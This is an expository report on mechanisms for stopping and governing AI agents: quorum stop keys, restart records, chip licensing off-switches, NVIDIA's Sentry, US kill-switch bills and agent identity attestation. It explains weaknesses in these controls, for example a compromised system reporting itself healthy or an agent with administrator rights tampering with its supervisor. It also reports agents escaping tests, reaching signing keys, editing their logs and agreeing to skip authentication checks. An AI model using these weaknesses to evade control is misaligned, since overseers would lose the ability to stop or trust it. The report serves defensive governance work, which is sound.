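Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing his share in a given year, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 key becomes unusable if at least three shares disappear. The probability is

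10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four unlucky holders. If thieves steal each share with the same probability, they also obtain a working key 0.12% of the time. Other rules trade one risk for the other.

| Holders needed | Chance that losses leave nobody able to sign | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
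| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

The first row describes five separate keys, any one of which can stop the system. The operator loses the ability to stop it only if all five are lost, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3.2 million. But the chance that a thief steals at least one key is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

These figures are too optimistic if one event can affect several holders. If all five use the same model of smart card, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw exposing every share, the risk of theft under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Holders may also have the same employer, work in the same building or answer to the same government, and a capable agent could send all five the same convincing report of a false emergency.

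The calculation also assumes that a holder who can act will do so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a February 2026 accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man's clothing caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but none did. He later died. Five people with stop keys might likewise each wait for someone else to act, so the operator should name one of them as the person on duty.

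### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A 23% risk of theft may be acceptable for a key that can only stop machines. A thief could use it to cause a false stop, which would last until the operator revoked the key and restarted the machines. Being unable to stop a dangerous system, or restarting one too early, could do more harm. An operator could therefore let any one of five people halt agent 17 but require three or four of them to sign a restart, using keys separate from their stop keys.

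This reasoning fails where stopping is dangerous. Perez notes that an unnecessary escalator stop can injure riders, and an agent that balances a power grid could cause a blackout if it halted abruptly. In such cases, the stop should switch to a backup system before halting the agent, or require a second person's approval.

With expiring permits, a single quorum rule can make stopping easier than restarting. If four of five holders must sign every renewal, any two can stop the fleet by refusing to sign. In general, an *m*-of-*n* permit key lets any *n* − *m* + 1 holders force a stop. The drawback of the 4-of-5 rule is the 2.3% chance that lost shares will shut down the fleet by accident.

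In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) build a similar asymmetry into a voting scheme for deployed agents. People affected by an agent spend a special currency to support or oppose it. For each side, the scheme adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, to favour broad support over wealth. Five supporters who spend 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 scores 36, so the margin is 64.

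A halted agent needs a larger margin to restart than a running agent needs to continue. If the thresholds were 50 and 20, for example, a margin of 30 would let a running agent continue but would not let a halted one restart. A separate safety limit overrides the vote, and the scheme excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. The scheme is a mathematical model that has not been tested on real agents. An agent might also win votes by manipulating the voters, which Chandra and colleagues regard as the main unsolved problem.

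They want a halt to be a pause with a fair review, partly because companies would resist an instant kill switch. But when an agent is breaking into other companies' systems, the pause has to come before the review.

### A signed record for lifting a halt

Rules on restarting are rarer than rules on stopping. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements to stop, and none fully specified when operation may resume.

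*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* proposes a technical rule for restarts. Its software halts an agent when the agent's behaviour drifts too far from a baseline or the software can no longer monitor it properly. If the problem passes quickly, the software resumes the agent automatically. Otherwise only a registered person can lift the halt, by signing a record with two parts:

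- The system writes the evidence: hashes of the baseline and the activity log, a drift score, the time, a unique event number and the cause of the halt.
- The person adds a name, a reason, the scope of the decision and one of three verdicts: resume, refuse, or change the baseline.

One signature covers both parts. The software cannot approve its own restart because it lacks the person's private key. It also cannot add an approver, because changing the list of registered people requires a signed record too. For important decisions, the operator can require several people to sign the same record.

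In simulated runs, the software halted 3,812 times. It lifted 2,012 halts automatically, and signed decisions settled the other 1,800. An automated policy made those decisions in place of people, so the runs provide little evidence of how well people would decide. With its default settings, the policy approved all 1,800 restarts. With stricter settings, it approved 1,037, refused 727 and changed the baseline in 36 cases. Under both settings, every halt ended in either an automatic restart or a signed decision.

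The software that checks the records detected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or replay one. In 7,000 further tests with up to three signers, it rejected records with too few signatures, a forged signature or the same signer counted twice. With the event-number check switched off, the software accepted the same approval 1,000 times, because every copy arrived within the permitted five minutes.

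The design does not protect against a stolen signing key or a signer who approves something harmful, although requiring several signers would help with both. Another weakness is that the halted system writes the evidence, so a compromised system could report that it is healthy and an honest signer might approve. The signer therefore needs information from outside the system, as the safety office does when it checks that a stop worked.

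### Who could order a stop under US proposals

In October 2026 Perez found that the United States had no federal law on stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws required reports, assessments or disclosures but gave nobody the power to halt a system. Later that month, Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when.

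The AI Kill Switch Act, or H.R. 9917, introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, gives a partial answer. The text that its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, posted would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

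- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction
- an AI system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- a system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disabling its safety restrictions.

Incidents during structured testing would not count. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the Secretary had no power to intervene. The government could have replied that the agents had left the test environment.

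The order would have to be proportionate. The initial definitions cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to obey while the Secretary reconsidered, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill before the U.S. Congress does not specify how a company should authenticate an order, who should hold a stop key, or who decides that a halted system may restart. Authentication matters because large fines encourage companies to obey quickly, which someone impersonating the Secretary could exploit. A signed order would help, but only if the company already had the department's public key.

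H.R. 9917 had supporters from both parties by early October, but PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed no recorded votes. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The Senate's counterpart, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, stalled sooner. Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul objected, citing risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt's (2026) opinion piece *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, which sided with Paul. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had already judged it essentially too late for Congress to act before the November elections.

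Better laws would solve only part of the problem. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while incidents of economic and informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority.

### Government, developer or both

Chandra and colleagues argue that when AI chips need a signed licence to run, whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority, regardless of the official rules. In their scheme, people vote on whether an agent may run, but the chip checks only the signature, so a key holder who ignored the vote could keep an unpopular agent running or stop a popular one. They therefore treat custody of the key as a central question of trust, and suggest giving it to a regulator, an escrow agent, or a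 group of representatives who must sign together.

Under H.R. 9917, the government would order a stop and the company would carry it out, so a company that thought an order unlawful could delay and risk a fine. If the government held the stop key itself, it would not need the company's cooperation.

The case for a government key is that a company may hesitate to shut down a profitable product or admit that it has lost control. In a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, a supporter argues that the government needs emergency authority to order a shutdown after a serious incident.

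Officials could misuse the key by acting without good evidence or to punish a company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but never published the order. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known. The government let access return in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode exposed enormous government power with no coherent legal framework to govern it.

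During a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to blacklist the company under a procurement law, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Anthropic could challenge the blacklisting in court, but officials with a stop key could have halted its systems before a judge heard the case.

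A developer that holds the stop key can act quickly, because its staff watch the system and know what a shutdown would break. But the developer has commercial reasons to wait, and it could also use the key to cut off a customer that competes with it. Its agents may be able to reach the key, as OpenAI's agents reached signing material inside the company's network. Government officials can still coerce the developer by threatening the company or the employees who hold the key.

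A developer may also learn of an incident too late. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. This supports giving more than one organisation the means to stop an agent, at least on each organisation's own systems.

The developer, a regulator, a cloud provider and two independent bodies could each hold a separate stop key, and a restart would require signatures from three of the five. No official or executive could then restart a dangerous system alone. Under an earlier proposal for AI chips, described on Slashdot, a regulator would renew the chips' licences and the chip maker would administer them. Its designers warned that criminals might attack the kill switch.

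Shared custody protects against coercion only if the holders are independent. If all five are in one country, its government can pressure three of them as easily as it could pressure one company. Holders spread across rival countries may refuse to restart a harmless system for political reasons.

With separate stop keys, any one holder could also halt the system repeatedly. The operator could limit this abuse by making a single holder's stop expire after, say, 72 hours unless two other holders confirmed it. But a rogue agent that could block the confirmations for that long would then restart automatically. For a system that could do serious harm, it would be safer to keep the stop in force until a quorum lifts it, and to revoke a holder's key if they misuse it.

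## Stop checks built into AI chips and servers

A stop key shared among five people has no effect on a machine that no longer checks their signatures. Two kinds of design put this check in hardware. One builds it into the AI chip, so that even the chip's owner cannot easily remove it. The other, from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs it on a second processor in the server. The owner controls that processor, but an agent should not be able to reach it.

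### Permits that run out with use

Under proposals for offline licensing, an AI chip would perform a set amount of work and then need a new signed licence to continue. The chip would need no network connection, because its owner could request the licence by email and carry the file into an isolated data centre. A thief or smuggler could use the chip only until its last licence ran out.

The chip also needs a meter that counts its work and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when its allowance runs out (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). The meter could count energy, memory transfers or clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. Intel's similar On Demand scheme already requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions, although those customers have less reason to attack the lock than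 a smuggler would.

A count of clock cycles looks much the same whether the chip is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so the authority has to judge the owner's plans before it grants the permit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using offline licensing to pause the largest AI training runs worldwide. They combine it with a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers and export controls, and expect the system to collapse if either the tracking or the legal rules are missing.

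### A version for existing chips

The simplest form of offline licensing needs no new chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed adding it through an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Each permit names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10^15, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

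When the chip starts, it checks that the permit names it, that the permit's serial number is higher than any the chip has used, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key in the firmware. It then records the serial number and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another permit.

This relies on three common security features. The chip must run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, refuse older versions that lack the permit check, and have some memory that its owner cannot easily rewrite. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that its H100, a widely used AI chip, has all three. Petrie estimated that developers would need about three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version.

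The protected memory could tightly limit the number of permits a chip can use. It may consist of tiny fuses that the chip burns permanently, with only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and burned one for each permit, its permits would have to last 18 days on average to cover five years, which is too long for an emergency stop. Alternatively, the chip could create a nonce at each start and ask the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old permits but requires an exchange of messages every time.

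The larger weakness is that the whole scheme depends on one piece of firmware. If the manufacturer signs a release with a flaw in the permit check, owners can exploit the flaw indefinitely by never installing the correction. NVIDIA made a similar mistake after it limited how fast some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency in 2021. It acknowledged that one of its driver releases had accidentally removed the limit on one model. Someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can also make firmware with no check, without needing the regulator's key.

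### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie later judged that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat the firmware version at a single point of failure. The 2025 design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each one enforces permits independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not work.
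2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and its owner sends them to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
4. The authoriser signs a permit for each nonce and returns it.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key hardwired into its circuit, and checks that the permit matches its current nonce. If so, it adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
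6. The block subtracts one for each operation and halts its logic when the allowance reaches zero.

The logic that a block controls can be simple as long as the chip cannot work properly without it. One block might add numbers, and another might route data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. If either stops, the chip's overall calculation goes wrong.

An owner could reuse a permit only if a new nonce happened to match an old one. To estimate the chance of that, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two permits per block per day for five years. Petrie puts the total at 36 trillion permits, but multiplying those figures gives 3.65 trillion. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible nonces, so the chance of a match is negligible with either total, and roughly 1 in 10^26 with the corrected one.

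The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Repeating the check in many blocks of a chip makes physical attacks much harder. Suppose an attacker can disable any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. If he had to disable 10,000 blocks, he would unlock only about one chip in 22,000, since 0.999^10,000 is about 0.000045. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A design error common to every block would let the attacker disable all 10,000 at once.

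Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography. The manufacturer would store 10,000 secret random bits in a non-cryptographic block and give the authoriser a copy. Each nonce would select 50 of these bits, and a valid permit would have to contain their values. After 100 permits, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. With a one-second delay per attempt, Petrie estimates that trying every combination would take about a year. This estimate holds only if the block keeps the same nonce after a wrong guess. If it issued a new one each time, some nonces would happen to select mostly known bits, and the average time would fall to about six weeks, even with another one-second delay for each new nonce.

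Nobody has built a chip with these blocks. The size estimates come from published circuits, and no attacker has tested the defences. Designing new chips takes years, and replacing old ones takes longer. The major chip designers would also have to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are meanwhile producing more and more chips without such controls.

### Where the secret goes

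HSMs and TPMs have to hide a private key from anyone who gets hold of the device. Petrie's main type of block stores only a public key, so someone who opens the chip and reads every circuit learns nothing that would help them sign a permit. They would have to alter the chip to use it without approval.

Security now depends on keeping the authoriser's private key secret. All blocks of this type accept the same signature, so a thief with that key could unlock them all at once. The usual response to a stolen key is to tell machines to reject it, but here the public key is part of the chip's circuitry and can't be changed, so the thief's permits could keep working for as long as the chips do.

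For this reason Petrie recommends keeping the authoriser's key in HSMs, in rooms with strictly controlled entry. Using the key should require several independent parties to cooperate, and encrypted backups should be kept in different places in case it is destroyed. Petrie also suggests giving each batch of chips its own key. If the keys are hardwired, this adds to the cost, because the pattern of at least one layer of the chip has to change for each batch.

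The figures in Petrie's nonce estimate imply that an authoriser's key would also have to sign two billion permits a day, or about 23,000 a second. That would take 21 HSMs at the speed Microsoft quotes for RSA signatures on its Azure Cloud HSM, though the exact number would differ because Petrie's blocks use a different signature method. People with smart cards could not approve each permit at that rate, but they could approve a list of chips and let the HSMs sign automatically for every chip on it. An attacker might then try to add chips to the list, which could be easier than stealing the key.

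### NVIDIA's separate processor

Unlike Petrie's blocks, which protect a regulator against a chip's owner, NVIDIA's products protect the owner against an agent. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, citing the recent escapes from test environments. The platform has a software layer called OpenShell and a second layer, Sentry, that runs on separate hardware.

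OpenShell is an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests. It can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page. The supervisor also holds the real login credentials and adds them to a request only after approving it, so the agent can't leak them.

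OpenShell runs on the server's main processor, alongside the agent. An agent that gained administrator rights there, as OpenAI's agents did, could probably interfere with the supervisor.

Sentry is meant to keep working in that case. It runs on BlueField-4, a network processor with its own software and memory. In NVIDIA's reference design, BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model. NVIDIA (2026) explained in October that Sentry inspects the messages between agent and model in both directions. Sentry also reads the memory of the agent's environment from outside, so it does not have to rely on what the agent reports about its own actions.

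Sentry's millisecond quarantine, which a companion post by NVIDIA (2026) also mentions, starts only after Sentry detects a policy breach, so harmful actions that the policy permits would not trigger it. An agent that loses its connection to the model can no longer decide what to do next, but programs it has already started do not need the model and might keep running on the server.

According to NVIDIA, a policy violation triggers Sentry's quarantine without a signed order. Whoever can edit the policy therefore controls the quarantine, as with a managed cloud HSM. The press nevertheless called Sentry a kill switch, for example in Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*.

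Attestation has a clearer role than signed orders. An AI-written summary on NVIDIA's October post mentions "attested telemetry", meaning activity records with signed evidence of their origin. NVIDIA already provides attestation for one of its network switches. Several small root-of-trust chips sign reports on the switch's firmware, and a TPM signs quotes covering its boot loaders, using keys that NVIDIA certifies. The owner of a BlueField card would want similar evidence about Sentry, because an altered version could report that a rogue agent was behaving well.

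| | Firmware permits | Embedded security blocks | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main opponent | Owner without approval | Owner without approval who can alter chips | Agent on the server |
| What causes a stop | Permit runs out | Allowance runs out | Agent breaks a policy |
| Who controls it | Regulator, and the maker that signs the firmware | Authoriser | Server's operator |
| Stage | Proposal | Proposal | Product announced in September 2026 |

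### The dispute over off-switches in chips

NVIDIA offers Sentry but opposes off-switches that other people control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, explained why in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip without its owner's consent is a permanent weakness that criminals and hostile states would exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed commercially.

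NVIDIA had reason to worry about trust because China's internet regulator had summoned it days earlier over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any. The allegation alone gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from other suppliers, and an actual off-switch would strengthen that reason.

Part of Reber's argument does not apply to Petrie's design. The blocks have no "off" command for an attacker to send. To disable the chips from outside, they would have to cut off the supply of permits until the existing ones ran out, or destroy every copy of the authoriser's key. The design is also public, whereas a backdoor depends on secrecy.

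Mistakes in the blocks themselves could still allow sabotage. Petrie requires that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or change results, but admits that a flaw could halt chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Leaks are a particular concern in isolated data centres, because the nonces, which are random numbers, have to leave the building. Petrie estimates their total size at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. An attacker could also hide stolen data in a nonce, because the owner cannot tell by looking at it whether it is really random.

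Abuse by the rightful key holder is harder to prevent, because the design is meant to stop a chip's owner from overruling the authoriser. A government could refuse permits to foreign hospitals or banks during a trade dispute. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much central control could hinder legitimate business, restrict innovation and infringe personal freedoms. Requiring several countries to approve each permit would not solve this, because a few of them could then block permits more easily.

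Manufacturers could misuse permits too. O'Gara and colleagues see an advantage in chip companies being able to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who use cheap gaming chips for large-scale AI training. A customer might well avoid the chip for this reason.

Supporters respond that the controls would affect few people, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. They add that the controls might open markets, because governments could allow exports of chips they could later disable. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments would need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing bans. Such chips would appeal most to buyers who cannot otherwise get advanced ones, since a buyer who can get a comparable chip without a permit check gains nothing by accepting the check.

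US lawmakers have so far focused on finding smuggled chips. Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require export-controlled AI chips to support location verification. As introduced, it would also require the Commerce Department to study further controls, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, but it would not require an off-switch. Like H.R. 9917, it will lapse when this Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

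O'Gara and colleagues describe one method of location verification in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Unlike Petrie's main design, this method needs a private key inside the chip. An owner who extracted that key could load it into a device in an approved country, which would answer the challenges while the real chip ran elsewhere.

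## Giving an agent an identity key tied to its machine

A location check can tie a signature to one chip, but a service that receives a request needs to know which agent sent it. A TPM identifies a computer, so it can't establish this alone. An operator can copy an agent, move it to another server, or run it beside two hundred others, all able to request signatures from the same TPM.

Three links can connect the hardware to the agent. The first identifies the machine requesting a credential, the second identifies the program on that machine making the request, and the third identifies the agent the program is running.

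### From the manufacturer to the machine

The first link usually starts with a manufacturer's certificate. NVIDIA's root certificate authority for its network switches, for example, certifies a second authority for TPM identities. That authority certifies others at the factories, and these certify the attestation key in each switch's TPM.

The owner can also issue the machine's identity. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, documentation from a company that sells identity software, compares the two approaches. The manufacturer's endorsement key needs no setup but identifies only a chip. An owner's certificate can carry a name such as "host-42", and the owner can replace or revoke it without the manufacturer. Before accepting one, SPIRL's server requires three proofs:

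- The TPM certifies that the owner-issued key and a fresh attestation key are in the same chip.
- The machine signs a nonce with the owner-issued key.
- The TPM passes the credential-activation test, which ties the attestation key to an approved endorsement key.

Someone who copies the certificate to another computer fails the first test, because that computer's TPM doesn't hold the key.

Some owners keep a list of their own TPMs. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes a setup in which an administrator gets a hash of each machine's endorsement key and creates an empty file on the server with the hash as its name. This removes the need for a manufacturer's certificate. But a software TPM has an endorsement key too, so the administrator has to be sure the hash came from real hardware.

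### From the machine to the program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming workloads, which are programs running on servers, and for giving them credentials. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. A SPIFFE name combines an organisation's domain with a path, such as "agent-17". According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, SPIRE issues a credential in two stages, using a central server and a helper program on each machine:

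1. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. It can use a TPM, a document from the cloud provider or a one-time token.
2. The server sends the helper the entries for programs allowed on that machine. Each entry pairs a name with conditions, such as a user account or a file path.
3. A program asks the helper for its identity.
4. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling and looks up the process's details. On a cluster, it may also ask the software that schedules programs there.
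5. If the details match an entry, the helper gives the program a certificate with that name.

Hardware may identify the machine, but identifying the program depends entirely on the kernel, so an administrator who controls the kernel can make any process look like agent 17's. The TPM check in SPIFFE's example setup also checks less than a TPM quote would. It tests whether the machine holds an approved endorsement key, and the instructions include no check of boot measurements, so a server with an altered kernel would presumably pass.

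The program's private key is not in the TPM either. SPIRE sends it to the program with the certificate, so an intruder with enough privileges can copy it from memory. Certificates in the example setup last one hour, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

### From the program to the agent

The kernel distinguishes only between processes, so if one program runs 200 agents in one process, SPIRE gives them all the same name. To tell them apart, the operator can start each agent as its own process. Otherwise, the agent runtime (the program that starts the agents and handles their network connections) must track which agent makes each request.

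| Link | Evidence | Who vouches | Who could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to machine | Certificate or listed hash for the TPM | The manufacturer or the owner | Someone with the manufacturer's signing key or access to the owner's list |
| Machine to program | User account, file path or service name | The kernel and SPIRE's helper | An administrator on the machine |
| Program to agent | The runtime's record of what it started | The runtime | Anyone who controls the runtime |

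A service can verify each piece of evidence separately and still accept a combination that doesn't belong together. *Session-Bound Agent Identity* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls this "context diversion". For example, a service might receive genuine evidence about host-42, a genuine certificate for agent 17 and a genuine permission that belongs to agent 18. The draft proposes accepting a request only if all the evidence describes the same interaction.

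### How agents log in today

Most agents have nothing like this chain. Ganesan cites figures for 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 8.5% used OAuth and 53% relied on static keys, which work for anyone who holds them until someone replaces them.

The figures come from a press release by the security company Astrix summarising *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study by one of its researchers, Skverer (2025). Skverer's team found 5,205 code repositories on GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file (its user instructions). About 30% did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe around 3,700 servers.

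The language model could not classify the credentials used by another 26.4% of servers. Among those it could classify, about 86% used static keys and 14% used OAuth. If every unclear case were OAuth, its share of all servers would rise to about 35%, still well below the 53% that used static keys. Static keys were therefore more common even in that case, but the exact shares are uncertain. The study is also more than a year old, and it measured what instructions recommend rather than what users do. Astrix also sells a product that addresses the problem.

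Even the 8.5% doesn't necessarily involve hardware. OAuth tokens normally work for whoever holds them, and Ganesan points out that the standard doesn't specify where a program keeps its keys. Ganesan also cites a survey by the security company GitGuardian that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were still valid.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, is meant to give agents the protection that passkeys give people. A passkey is a key pair made for a single website, often held in secure hardware. The browser supplies the site's address, so a user who falls for a fake login page has no key that works there. Agents can't use passkeys directly because a person has to approve each login, usually with a touch or a fingerprint.

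In Ganesan's design, the runtime takes the browser's place. It reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the daemon, a separate background program that holds the agent's keys. The model can send a request to publish a package, but it cannot set the address that goes into the signature. If planted text sends agent 17 to a fake package registry, the daemon has no key for that address.

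There is some evidence that models shouldn't control identity checks. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were instructed to authenticate each other. In one run, both agreed to skip the check in one direction. The researchers attributed this to the models treating the rule as negotiable.

Before agent 17 can use a service, its operator registers it there:

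1. The runtime asks the service to register the agent, and the service returns a nonce.
2. The daemon creates a key pair for that service alone and produces an attestation that includes the nonce.
3. The daemon shows a person a draft mandate, which sets out in plain language what the agent may do. The person signs it with a passkey.
4. The service checks the attestation, the person's signature and the mandate. It then stores the agent's public key under the person's account, where the person can revoke it separately.

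Agent 17's mandate might let it read two repositories and propose changes until Friday, and let it publish a package only with fresh approval. The mandate would also specify the agent's key, the daemon, the minimum level of key protection, and whether the agent may delegate work.

To log in, the daemon checks the request against the mandate. It then signs the service's address and challenge, the requested action, a hash of the mandate, the level of protection and a counter. Because one signature covers all of these, an attacker cannot combine agent 17's login with agent 18's mandate. The service replies with a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. When an action needs fresh approval, the approval covers only that action.

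The daemon also writes a signed record of every request it grants or refuses. Each record includes a hash of the one before, and each login carries the latest hash, so services hold evidence that would expose later changes to the log. This would improve on logs that agents can edit, as some of OpenAI's agents did. But the records cover only actions that need a signature. In another IETF draft, *AEP over RATS*, Sokolov (2026) adds that a runtime's record of its own actions remains a self-report until separately checked evidence about the platform supports it.

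The Agent Authenticator is a design without a full implementation. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed or usability, and the security analysis is informal. The design also makes the approver's passkey valuable to a thief, who, if able to use it, could sign new mandates and approve the actions that mandates restrict.

### Four levels of protection

Services would struggle to interpret every hardware maker's attestation format. In Ganesan's design, a verifier therefore translates the evidence into one of four assurance levels (ALs), and a service can set a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval".

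| Level | Where the key is | Example | What an administrator on the host could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code | A refund agent in an encrypted virtual machine on an AMD processor | Stop the agent, but not read its key |
| AL2 | In secure hardware, with the agent's software outside it | A coding agent on a laptop with a TPM | Use the key, but not copy it |
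| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, or no key beyond a cloud login | An agent in an ordinary cloud container | Copy the key or take over the login |
| AL0 | In ordinary software | An agent whose key is in a file | Copy the key |

Level 2 includes any TPM 2.0, so a service can't tell from the level whether the agent's key is in a separate chip or a firmware TPM. Some agents are also hard to assign to a level. In Saboo and Dong's refund example, the agent's key is in a cloud HSM, which suggests level 2, but the agent reaches the HSM through a cloud account that is not tied to a particular machine, which is closer to level 1.

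The levels also measure how well the hardware protects a key, not how certain it is that the right agent is using it. *draft-lombardo-wimse-workload-identity-authentication-levels* (Lombardo, Levy and Saxe, 2025) proposed separate scales for a machine's identity and its authentication. A service could use these to distinguish a well-protected key on an unknown machine from a poorly protected key on a known one.

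### Detecting a copied key

Each login includes a counter meant to reveal clones. The counter must rise every time, and a service revokes the key if it receives a number no higher than the last one.

Suppose a thief copies agent 17's key when the counter stands at 100. He can put any number in his own logins, so he chooses 1,000 and the service accepts it. When the real agent next logs in with 101, the service detects that the counter has gone backwards and revokes the key. The thief can use the key until that login, and any token he has obtained until it expires. The login comes within about 17 seconds if the agent signs in 5,000 times a day at regular intervals. If the agent has finished its work and never logs in again, the theft goes unnoticed.

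The service can't identify the genuine copy, so revocation cuts off both. It could also cut off an agent that nobody has cloned. If the agent sends logins 101 and 102 at almost the same time and 102 arrives first, 101 looks like it came from a clone. A real implementation would need to accept logins that arrive slightly out of order or make the agent wait for each reply before sending the next login.

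A working TPM chip should never release a key, so the counter is mainly a backup safeguard there. It would be more useful with software keys and virtual TPMs. If an operator copied a virtual machine together with its virtual TPM, two agents would have the same key, and the counter would reveal the mistake once both had logged in to the same service.

### Measuring several agents as one system

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system built to run many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the cloud provider cannot read. Omega's Trusted Agent Platform can show which model agent 17 is using, which neither SPIRE's name nor Ganesan's level 2 shows.

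The paper's example is a compliance application in which one agent summarises sensitive employee data and a second finds documents for the first. The result depends on both agents' programs, an outside company's model, the employer's own adjustments to that model, and the rules on which tools the agents may use. Measuring the virtual machine alone would leave out much of this.

Omega therefore builds its evidence in layers:

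1. At start-up, the processor measures a small trusted monitor, which measures the rest of the platform. The platform also checks the attestation of the graphics processor that runs the model.
2. The user sends a nonce, receives signed evidence about the platform and sets up an encrypted connection.
3. The first time an application runs, Omega measures its agents, models, adjustments and rules, and stores the results.
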